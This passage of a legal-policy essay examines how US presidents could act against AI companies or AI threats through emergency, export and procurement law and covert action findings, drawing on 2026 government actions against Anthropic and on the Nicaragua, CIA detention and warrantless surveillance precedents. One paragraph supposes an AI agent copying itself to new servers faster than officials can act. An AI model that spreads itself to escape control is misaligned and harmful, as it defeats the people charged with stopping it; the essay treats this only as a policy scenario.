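### The powers a president would use instead

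A president who wanted to act against an American AI company would look to emergency, procurement and trade laws. Congress wrote these laws for other problems, so their notice rules differ widely.

| Power | What it could do to an AI company | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make the company put government orders first | No advance notice to Congress of an individual order |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | Published emergency declaration, sent to Congress immediately; prior consultation where possible; immediate report |
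| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Close or take over communications facilities | Presidential proclamation; no separate notice to committees in the section |
| Export controls by "is informed" letter | Require a license before foreigners get access | Private letter to the company; no advance notice to Congress |
| Supply-chain designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclude the company's products from national security systems | Notice to congressional committees, with reasons and the milder measures considered |
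| Presidential emergency action documents | Unknown, because the drafts are secret | None for the drafts; after signature, whatever the underlying law requires |

The Defense Production Act is better suited to compelling work than to stopping it. Officials could use it to demand computing capacity or access to a model, but a shutdown order would be harder to justify. Section 706 of the Communications Act is even less suited to ordering a shutdown. Congress wrote it for radio stations and telephone and telegraph lines, and its power over wire facilities is available only after the president proclaims a war or threat of war. It is also unclear whether a data center would count as a wire facility.

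IEEPA covers only threats that come largely from outside the country, and it is the hardest of these laws to use in secret because the president must publish the emergency declaration. But the Justice Department memorandum shows that a declaration can contain very little. President Carter's 1979 declaration on Iran described the threat in one sentence. The memorandum also reported that presidents usually consulted only a small group of congressional leaders.

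A president can avoid declaring a new emergency by relying on an existing one, such as the emergency over foreign threats to American information technology declared in Executive Order 13873. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the order a poor basis for restricting an American AI model because it targets imports and foreign adversaries. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

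Presidential emergency action documents are orders and proclamations that officials draft before a crisis so that a president can sign them quickly. They create no new power, so a signed document would have to rely on a statute or on the president's claimed constitutional authority, which an earlier administration invoked for warrantless surveillance after 2001. But because the drafts are secret, Congress cannot object to the legal theory before a president uses it.

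Export controls have become easier to use quietly. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, when the Commerce Department restricted exports for foreign policy reasons, it had to consult the affected industries, consult Congress where possible, notify Congress and submit a report. In 2026, the department used a letter to restrict two AI models.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Before that letter, the administration had publicly used procurement law against the same company. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential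 and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without restrictions.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal paperwork under section 3252 followed on March 3.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three measures, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Her final ruling on August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. It also held that section 3252 addresses covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly refused contract terms.

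The ruling is unusually good evidence about notice to Congress. Section 3252 requires the secretary to explain which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical notices that left out this explanation. The government argued that the omission was harmless, in part because Congress had not asked for more. The court answered that Congress's silence did not show what it would have done with a proper briefing. The court also noted that the risk assessment came from the official who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

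Anthropic's lawsuit exposed these defects, and Anthropic could sue only because it knew about the designation. It saw the internal documents behind the designation only after it sued. A required explanation gave the judge something specific to check, but a company under a gag order, or one that didn't know why its servers had failed, would have much more trouble getting its case before a judge.

The government has done better in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The government had also excluded Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law, and challenges to such orders go directly to that court. The court declined to suspend the order in April (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026), and a divided panel upheld it on September 25 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the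 court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that the full court will probably rehear the case, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The June 12 export order

The June letter was much closer to a secret emergency action. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cyberdefense partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either version. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so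 it suspended both versions for everyone.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government doesn't publish these letters, and the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Anthropic announced the letter within a few hours, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16.

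The order's legal basis was weak in places. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

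Commerce could argue that access to a model can transfer some of its technology, because a foreign lab can send the model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the framework "facially plausible" because export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a controlled hacking tool. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter targeted the models themselves and identified no such item. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

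The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the result could make a cyber weapon operable. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, and later reported that several less capable models could find the same ones. Both accounts come from interested parties, but Anthropic did train a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

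On June 26, Commerce exempted selected partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. The letter that took two models away from users worldwide carried the commerce secretary's signature, whereas a covert action finding would have required the president's signature and a report to Congress.

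### Requests and unpublished rules

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. In late June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It also agreed to let the administration screen users (Ruwitch and Simon 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step. None of the notice rules in the table covers a request that a company accepts.

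How voluntary such an agreement is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. OpenAI had seen the government force a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the new process for early government access.

Executive Order 14409, which the president issued on June 2, created that process and disclaims any licensing requirement. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok 2026) explains that the government will classify the test for which models are covered, and that the NSA director makes the final decision. The order doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress.

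Officials finished the framework in August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because an attacker could learn from them which weaknesses the government can't detect, but that reason doesn't extend to the whole framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simple threshold, such as the amount of computing power behind a model, so that developers know whether the government will review their work. The same article describes a bill that would make Commerce notify congressional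 leaders when it receives a report of a serious AI incident. That requirement would not by itself cover the department's own orders.

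## Writing the finding: how broad the authorization may be

If an action against an AI target abroad needs a finding, the president must decide how much the finding will cover. It can authorize a single operation, such as disabling specific servers in one city. A standing finding authorizes a class of operations against a class of threats, and officials choose the targets later.

The U.S. Code allows both broad and narrow findings. Section 3093 doesn't require a finding to name a target, a country, a method or an end date. The 1974 law had stricter wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required the president to find that "each such operation" was important to national security and to describe its scope to Congress. The current law defines covert action as an "activity or activities", so one finding can cover a long campaign.

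The main argument for a standing finding is that officials often can't name the target in advance. If a gang moves a stolen model between rented servers every few days, a finding that lists one address may be useless by the time anyone acts on it. Detailed limits can also confuse the people who must follow them. In *Company Man*, a memoir of three decades as a CIA lawyer, Rizzo (2014) calls the memoranda President Clinton signed in 1998 and 1999 "confusing and contradictory". He writes that they let the CIA kill Osama bin Laden, "maybe", but with many conditions.

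The argument for a single-operation finding is that the president decides on the act itself, whereas under a standing finding the president approves a category and a subordinate decides who belongs in it. A standing finding also leaves members of Congress unable to judge specific operations, because nobody has planned them yet.

### Significant changes and undertakings

The main limit on a broad finding is the duty to report any later "significant change" or "significant undertaking". A president who signs a very broad finding must still notify Congress of the major operations that follow, even when the finding already authorizes them.

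To decide whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider six factors.

| Factor | How it might arise in action against AI infrastructure |
|---|---|
| Significant risk of loss of life | Cutting power to a data center that a hospital relies on |
| Need for wider authority, including for research, development or operations | Developing a kind of sabotage tool that the CIA has no authority to build |
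| Significant spending | Buying a hosting company to gain access to its servers |
| Funding that requires notice under section 3094 | Drawing on the CIA's contingency reserve |
| Significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods | Relying on an informant inside the target lab |
| Foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity leaked | Disabling machines in an allied country |

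The president has to consider these factors, but none of them automatically triggers notice. They also apply only to undertakings, and the statute doesn't define a significant change. A president who decides that a step is insignificant doesn't have to report that decision to Congress, so the committees may never get a chance to disagree.

The list also has no factor that directly covers harm to bystanders short of death. This gap matters for AI because many unrelated customers may share a data center. An attack that erased thousands of companies' files might count as significant only because of the diplomatic risk.

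### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

The duty to report later steps grew out of a dispute over Nicaragua, where the CIA was supporting the Contra rebels. The Senate's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984) describes how the program grew beyond what senators thought they had agreed to, which was an effort to stop Nicaragua from arming rebels in neighboring countries. After Senator Patrick Leahy visited the region in January 1983, the committee concluded that the program was expanding and that the administration was unsure of the objective.

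In May 1983 the committee complained that the program wasn't specific enough about what the CIA was doing and why. It refused to approve more money until the president signed a new finding. CIA Director William Casey brought an outline in August, and the administration revised it after senators objected that it was too broad. Casey and Secretary of State George Shultz presented the signed version on September 20, and the committee approved the funds almost unanimously.

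Senators had forced a president to rewrite a finding, which is about as much influence as the system gives them. Over the following months, the CIA still attacked and mined Nicaragua's harbors. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi report that CIA officers led the attacks, although the finding had indicated that no Americans would be involved.

The Senate committee learned of the mining only after the CIA had substantially finished it. Its vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, said the committee's first notice was one obscure sentence in a two-hour meeting on March 8, 1984. The House committee had received a briefing on January 31. Casey initially told CIA employees that the agency had fully met its legal duties, but on April 26 he apologized to the senators and accepted that the agency had not adequately informed them.

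The law at the time required advance notice of "any significant anticipated intelligence activity". The Senate committee and the administration had no shared understanding of when that covered a new tactic in an approved program, so they signed an agreement on June 6, 1984, to define it. A step within an existing program would require advance notice if it was inherently significant, for example because it was politically sensitive, risked bad consequences, changed the program's scope or involved US personnel. A step could also be significant because the president, or anyone more senior than routine steps required, had approved it. The committee would tell the director, program by program, what else it wanted to hear about in advance.

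An addendum two years later gave more examples for paramilitary programs, including the first decision to supply significant military equipment. It also covered unusual foreign participation and any presidential decision to waive an executive order on covert action. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Activities* (1989) notes that when Casey agreed to this addendum in June 1986, he had been withholding the Iran arms finding from the committee for five months.

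Congress wrote parts of these agreements into the 1991 law. But the six factors it added in 2010 omit two of the clearest tests, whether US personnel take part and whether the president personally approved the step. An investigator could check either in the records, but "significant risk" is always open to argument. Moynihan defended the presidential test in 1984, arguing that if the mining was important enough for the president to approve, it was important enough to tell the committee. The statute also has no equivalent of the committee's list for each program. For an AI program, such a list might include any action in an allied country and any attack on equipment shared by uninvolved customers.

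### The memorandum of September 17, 2001

Six days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed a memorandum of notification that became the basis for the CIA's secret prisons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) quotes the memorandum's central clause, which authorized the CIA director to run operations "designed to capture and detain" people who posed "a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or US interests, or who were "planning terrorist activities".

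The CIA previously had limited authority to detain specific, named people pending formal criminal charges. The new clause instead described a kind of person, and left the CIA considerable discretion over whom to hold, on what evidence and for how long. According to a heading in the Senate study, the agency then delegated "blanket" detention approvals to CIA officers in a location redacted in the public version.

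Congress knew how broad the authority was. Rizzo, who helped draft the memorandum, writes that the intelligence committees received it a day after Bush signed it, and that members of both parties asked whether it was enough. One short paragraph of the memorandum covered capture and detention, and another covered killing.

The CIA took custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in the spring of 2002. By January 2003 it had detained 40 people, and the Senate study eventually identified 119. Some did not meet even the memorandum's loose standard. In December 2003 CIA personnel reported the "unsettling discovery" that the agency was holding a number of people about whom it knew "very little". A named list would have required someone to write down each name before the CIA acted, though it would not have prevented every mistaken detention.

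The most important dispute is whether the memorandum authorized harsh interrogation. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the document didn't mention interrogation. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, wrote in the foreword to its study that the September 2001 authorities did not authorize or "contemplate coercive interrogations".

The CIA treated interrogation as part of the program that the memorandum had created. When CIA Director George Tenet issued interrogation guidelines in January 2003, their title described the interrogations as "conducted pursuant to" the memorandum. Rizzo's account of the morning of the attacks helps explain this reading. He wrote "capture, detain and question" in his notes, because a dead terrorist couldn't reveal the next plot. If the purpose of capturing people was to learn what they knew, permission to capture them would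 already cover questioning them.

That is a good argument for ordinary questioning, but a poor one for waterboarding. Rizzo also writes that the manner of questioning "did not cross my mind" that morning. If the final text was silent on methods too, Bush can hardly have approved particular methods by signing it. In July 2002 the CIA asked the Justice Department to approve coercive techniques. The department's answer addressed whether the techniques were legal, which is separate from whether the president had authorized them. According to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed Bush on the specific techniques until April 2006.

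The duty to report significant changes and undertakings existed in 2002, though the six factors did not. The interrogation program would have met several of them. One detainee died in November 2002, probably of cold, and by 2006 the main contract was worth more than $180 million. The prisons also depended on secret arrangements with foreign governments. Yet the CIA first briefed the Senate committee's leaders on the techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had used them. It did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, after 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered its custody, and some of what it told them was inaccurate.

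### The reported authorization for Venezuela

On October 15, 2025, President Trump confirmed that he had authorized covert CIA action in Venezuela. Barnes and Pager, in *Donald Trump boat attacks*, reported that the finding allowed lethal operations there and other operations around the Caribbean. It permitted the CIA to act against President Nicolás Maduro or his government, alone or alongside a larger military operation.

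On December 24, the CIA used a drone to strike a dock in Venezuela that US officials believed the gang Tren de Aragua was using, according to The Intercept (2025). Nobody was there. CNN (2025) called it the first known US attack inside the country. CNN had also reported that the military had legal authority to strike suspected traffickers only at sea. If so, the CIA finding made possible an attack that the military then lacked the legal authority to carry out.

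The finding's text remains secret, and the public accounts of its purpose differ. Trump gave two reasons, drug smuggling and Venezuela's supposed release of prisoners into the United States, while officials privately told Barnes and Pager that the goal was to drive Maduro from power. A strike on a smugglers' dock fits the drug-smuggling reason fairly well, but a coup would fit only the goal the officials described. In the BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action*, former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos says "nobody knows" what the authorization is.

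Bombing another country's territory looks like a significant undertaking because of the diplomatic risk and the danger to anyone who might have been on the dock. Newsday (2025) noted the general duty to inform senior members of Congress, but the press reports don't make clear whether Trump gave separate notice of this strike.

US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the CIA's deputy director as saying that the agency's cyber operations provided the intelligence for the raid. This doesn't show that the raid relied on the finding, because gathering intelligence falls outside the definition of covert action and an openly acknowledged raid has its own legal basis. A president can use a finding for one step in a campaign and other powers for the next, so someone who read the whole finding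 might still not know how far the campaign could go.

### Two model findings for an AI threat

For the criminal group abroad that is attacking hospitals with a stolen American model, a narrow finding might read as follows.

> I find that disabling the servers that run a stolen copy of [model] at [address] in [country] is necessary to support the US objective of stopping [group]'s attacks on hospitals, and is important to national security. The CIA may disable these servers through their network connections. The National Security Agency may assist. No third party will take part. The CIA may not damage other customers' systems or take any step that it expects to endanger life. This authority ends 30 days after I sign it.

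An open-ended finding for the same threat might use the approach of the September 2001 memorandum.

> I find that countering foreign persons and organizations whose use or development of advanced AI poses a continuing, serious threat to the United States is necessary to support the US objective of preventing AI-enabled attacks, and is important to national security. The CIA Director may take any action abroad that the Director considers necessary to disrupt such activities, including action against data centers, networks, suppliers and personnel. The National Security Agency and the Department of Defense may assist, and foreign governments and private parties may take part.

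Either could satisfy section 3093, but they would have very different effects on what happened next.

| Later act | Narrow finding | Open-ended finding |
|---|---|---|
| The group restarts the same servers ten days later, and the CIA disables them again | Covered without fresh notice | Covered, probably without fresh notice |
| The group moves the model to an allied country, and the CIA disables the new servers | Needs new authority and notice | Covered; fresh notice only if the president considers it significant |
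| A recruited technician sets fire to the data center's cooling equipment | Needs new authority and notice | Covered; the risk to life is a strong reason for notice |
| The CIA sabotages a foreign lab that has attacked nobody | Needs new authority and notice | Covered if the director considers its work a serious threat; fresh notice only if the president considers it significant |
| The CIA secretly detains one of the lab's engineers | Needs new authority and notice | Disputed, because the text mentions "personnel" but not detention |
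| Federal agents seize model weights from a company in California | Not covered | Not covered, because the finding authorizes action only abroad |

A conscientious president would notify Congress of most of the later acts under the open-ended finding, but a less conscientious one could call each a routine application of a policy Congress already knew about. Detaining the engineer would start the same argument as the CIA's interrogations did, with one side citing the finding's purpose and the other objecting that the finding did not mention the act.

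The narrow finding would be slower if the group kept moving, but each move might require only a phone call, because the president can approve an emergency finding orally.

An AI agent could copy itself to new servers before officials can reach the president. For that case, a drafter could leave the location open but specify the method. The CIA could disconnect any foreign server on which it had confirmed a copy of a named agent. It could not destroy equipment or erase other people's data, and it would have to report each disconnection to Congress within a day. Officials could then act as quickly as a standing finding allows, but could not invent new methods. The September 2001 memorandum, by contrast, left both the choice of targets and their treatment largely to the CIA.

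### Whether expiry dates would have helped

Section 3093 sets no expiry date for findings. Barnes and Pager report that new administrations often reauthorize earlier findings. Rizzo believed that the September 2001 memorandum was still in force when his memoir came out more than twelve years later, although in 2009 President Obama had barred the CIA from holding detainees for more than a short time.

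An annual expiry date would have made no difference to the strike on the dock in Venezuela. Trump had been back in office for less than a year, so any finding he had signed in that term would still have been valid.

The Senate committee effectively forced a new finding on Nicaragua in September 1983, but the CIA went beyond it within months. Advance notice of the mining of Nicaragua's harbors would have been more useful than another finding. Congress had more effect in October 1984, when it cut off money for the program until the end of February 1985 and required a joint resolution to restart it. An expiry date that only Congress can extend is a much stronger check than one the president can extend alone, as George W. Bush did about every 45 days for years with a secret surveillance program.

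Renewal might have helped most with the September 2001 memorandum, but the timing would have mattered. A 180-day limit would have expired on March 16, 2002, before the CIA had taken its first detainee, and officials would have had nothing to report. A one-year limit would have expired on September 17, 2002, about six weeks after the Justice Department approved the interrogation techniques and before most of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. Bush would almost certainly have renewed the memorandum, and Congress was unlikely to object. But if renewal had required a list of what the CIA had done under the document, the agency's lawyers would have had to either add coercive interrogation to the text or knowingly leave it out.

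## Getting legal clearance inside the executive branch

Before a president signs a finding, or a cabinet secretary sends a secret order to an AI company, government lawyers normally decide whether it is legal. When the action is secret, they may be the only lawyers who ever do, because people can't sue over an action they don't know about.

The agency proposing the action starts with its own lawyers, who for covert action are usually in the CIA's Office of General Counsel. An interagency group of lawyers, which several administrations have used, may then review the draft finding. Deeks considers this group a real safeguard against illegal proposals. A State Department lawyer, for example, may raise a problem that the CIA's lawyers missed or preferred to leave alone. Section 3093 forbids a finding to authorize anything unlawful, but it doesn't require the group's review or name anyone who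 must check. Orders under other laws may get even less review, as the Commerce Department's June 12 letter to Anthropic did.

Hard or disputed questions go to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department that advises the White House and the agencies. OLC also reviews every proposed executive order, along with other documents that need the president's formal approval.

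### Why an OLC opinion settles the matter

Agencies generally treat OLC's opinions as binding. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in October 2003, explains why in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield*. The Constitution lets the president decide what the law means for the executive branch. The attorney general exercises that power for the president and delegates it to OLC. An agency lawyer who thinks OLC is wrong can argue, but the agency will follow OLC's opinion unless the president overrules it.

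The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) also interprets the notice rules themselves. Its 1986 opinion *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* gave presidents wide discretion over when to tell Congress about a covert action.

An opinion also protects the people who rely on it. Rizzo, the former CIA lawyer, called such an opinion a "golden shield". Under a doctrine called entrapment by estoppel, the government violates due process if it prosecutes someone for doing what an authorized official told them was legal, as long as they relied on the advice reasonably. Later administrations also have a reason not to prosecute, since officials would stop trusting OLC's advice if a new attorney general could prosecute them for following it. Eric Holder condemned the CIA's interrogation program as unlawful before becoming attorney general, but in office he declined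 to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance.

The protection doesn't cover conduct that goes beyond the opinion, and Goldsmith doubts that the restraint between administrations will survive the current one. Even so, a White House that wants nervous officials to carry out a risky order has a strong reason to get a favorable opinion, and a badly reasoned opinion may work almost as well as a sound one.

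OLC opinions can stay secret for years. If the program is classified, the opinion usually is too. The government can also withhold it as confidential legal advice, as part of the discussion before a decision, or as a communication with the president. Anyone can challenge these claims by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, but they first have to learn that the opinion exists. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to confirm to a Senate committee that OLC had written one about military strikes on suspected drug boats. According to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* (2025), a nominee for Army general counsel acknowledged the opinion at another hearing the same day.

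### How President Bush's surveillance program was cleared

The best-documented example of secret legal clearance is the surveillance that President George W. Bush authorized after the September 11 attacks. It resembles a secret AI emergency action more than most covert action does, because much of it took place inside the United States and relied on private companies. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes it. Their classified companion volume (2009), which the government later released with redactions, adds many names and dates.

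The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required a court order for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. NSA Director Michael Hayden thought that process was too slow. In the days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help it draft an amendment that would let the president proceed without court orders. On September 20, the NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, to ask whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no record of a reply.

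Instead, David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, drafted a presidential authorization. Hayden gave technical advice but said that the NSA's general counsel had no part in the drafting. Bush signed the document on October 4, 2001. That same day, Attorney General John Ashcroft learned about the program and certified the authorization's "form and legality."

The authorization let the NSA intercept international calls and emails and collect records of who had contacted whom. It also covered purely domestic communications. Hayden, the head of the NSA, didn't realize this until Addington mentioned it at a meeting about renewing the document. Hayden then told him that the NSA would not collect purely domestic communications.

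Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days and had signed 43 authorizations by December 2006. The procedure was demanding on paper, since each renewal needed a new threat assessment, a legal review and several senior signatures.

CIA terrorism analysts started the early assessments without knowing about the program or why anyone wanted their work. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph saying that terrorists were able and willing to attack the United States again and recommending the surveillance. The chief of staff recalled that either Gonzales or Addington had first supplied this paragraph. CIA lawyers then checked whether the draft made a compelling case for renewal and asked the analysts for more if it didn't. OLC used the finished memorandum to judge whether the threat still justified surveillance without warrants.

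No director ever refused to sign the memoranda, which intelligence officials came to call the "scary memos". Analysts who later took over the work said that the evidence of a threat from al-Qaeda was overwhelming. A senior OLC official told the inspectors general that the main purpose of frequent renewal was to assess the program's value and effectiveness, but the memoranda didn't routinely discuss whether the surveillance was helping. If a renewal depends only on whether the threat still exists, officials will almost always renew. A 45-day review of an emergency order against an AI model would have the same weakness if officials assessed whether advanced models were dangerous but not whether the order had made anyone safer.

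### One lawyer's opinions

John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, was the only lawyer in the office who knew about the surveillance program until he left in May 2003. Jay Bybee, his supervisor for most of that time, learned of Yoo's role from the press. Yoo had analyzed hypothetical surveillance before the program began, but he finished his first opinion on the program itself on November 2, four weeks after it started. He wrote in that opinion that secrecy and time pressure had prevented the office's usual review.

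Yoo argued that Congress could not use FISA to restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. He added that lawyers should read FISA as leaving that power alone because Congress had not clearly tried to restrict it.

Yoo's successors found serious problems with his opinion. FISA allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and chosen a limit. Yoo didn't mention that provision or *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's leading case on conflicts between presidential power and acts of Congress. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, which was in some ways the worst mistake, because an opinion can clear only the activities it describes. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been certifying the program under a "misimpression" of what it involved.

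More readers might have caught these errors, but Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could know about it. Ashcroft asked for access for his deputy and chief of staff, but the White House refused. It also kept the NSA's inspector general out until August 2002. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate."

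### The confrontation of March 2004

After Yoo left, the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to advise Ashcroft on the program. Philbin noticed the problems within months and pressed Addington to give access to Goldsmith, the new head of OLC, which happened in November 2003. Philbin and Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while they prepared a new analysis. In December they warned Gonzales and Addington that the program might not be able to continue in its current form. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, gained access in late January and agreed with Philbin and Goldsmith.

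The existing authorization was due to expire on March 11, 2004. On March 4, Ashcroft agreed with Comey about the legal problems. Hours later, Ashcroft was hospitalized with severe pancreatitis, leaving Comey in charge. Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House on March 6 that some activities had to stop. On March 9, Cheney warned Comey that refusing to certify the program would put "thousands" of lives at risk.

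On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. According to Comey, Ashcroft described his legal concerns, then told them he wasn't the attorney general and pointed to Comey.

Bush renewed the program the next morning without the Justice Department's agreement. Gonzales certified it instead, and the new text asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced FISA and any other conflicting law. Gonzales told Goldsmith that the Justice Department should not contradict the president's interpretation.

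On March 12 Goldsmith advised Comey in a one-page memorandum that Bush's determination bound the whole executive branch. Comey decided not to pull the FBI out of the program, which legal disagreement alone had failed to stop.

The officials could still resign. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and FBI Director Robert Mueller wrote one by hand at about 1:30 a.m. on March 12. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone that morning. Comey came away believing that Bush's staff hadn't fully informed the president of the department's objections. Gonzales rejected Comey's advice in writing on March 16, but the next day Bush decided to change some activities and end others that the department considered unlawful.

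On May 6 Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion that gave what remained of the program a different legal basis, the law Congress had passed in September 2001 authorizing force against those responsible for the attacks. The government put the program under court orders in stages between 2004 and 2007.

### What Congress heard

| Date | Who heard | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2, 2001 | The House intelligence committee, and members of the Senate committee by telephone | Hayden's expansion of NSA collection under existing authority, before the program began |
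| October 25, 2001 | Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss (House committee); Bob Graham and Richard Shelby (Senate committee) | The program, three weeks after it began |
| March 10, 2004 | The Gang of Eight: Bill Frist, Tom Daschle, Dennis Hastert, Pelosi, Pat Roberts, Jay Rockefeller, Goss and Jane Harman | The dispute with the Justice Department |
| October 2001 to January 2007 | Various members and staff | About 49 NSA briefings in all, 17 of them before the press revealed the program in December 2005 |

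The first briefing on the program went only to the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, an even smaller group than the Gang of Eight. Three weeks earlier, the full House intelligence committee had heard about a more modest expansion of surveillance.

The White House consulted eight congressional leaders on March 10 because the Justice Department had raised legal objections to the program, but it invited no one from the department. Gonzales reported that the leaders agreed the program should continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle later denied that there had been any such consensus.

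### Whether internal review worked

The case for internal review is that the Justice Department's lawyers forced a change when nobody else had. Senior members of the intelligence committees had known about the program since October 2001, and the presiding judge of the secret surveillance court had known since January 2002, but no outside body had forced a change by March 2004. The lawyers knew more of the facts than the committee members or the judge, and they could withhold the attorney general's certification, which the White House valued even though no law required it. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the certification reassured both the NSA and the cooperating companies.

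Yet the correction took more than 29 months, and much of it depended on luck. Yoo left, the White House picked a successor who read the statute carefully, and Philbin got Goldsmith admitted to the program, although Bybee never had been. Another lawyer in Philbin's place might have kept approving the renewals. The changes were also partial, since the NSA kept intercepting international communications without warrants under Goldsmith's new theory.

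The threat to resign worked partly because resignations could have exposed the secret. If the heads of the Justice Department and the FBI had left in the same week, reporters would have asked why. A president who has filled those posts with loyalists has less reason to fear resignations. Goldsmith's recent essay describes strict loyalty screening for appointees, quick dismissal for dissent, and an executive order that makes the legal views of the president and the attorney general controlling for all officials.

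Some of the program's early failures would have been easy to prevent. A rule could have required the head of OLC and at least one other lawyer to read the opinion and compare it with what the agency was doing. This would have added very little risk of a leak, since 80 or 90 NSA employees heard about the program at Hayden's first briefing.

### The boat strikes and the raid on Venezuela

OLC's opinions clearing two recent military campaigns show how much secrecy can vary. On September 2, 2025, President Trump announced the first US strike on a boat that he said was carrying drug traffickers. The administration had sought OLC's view in July, amid doubts inside the government about the plan's legality, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*. But as in 2001, the written opinion came after the operation had begun. Senator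 Blumenthal's office (2025) noted that it is dated September 5, three days after the announcement.

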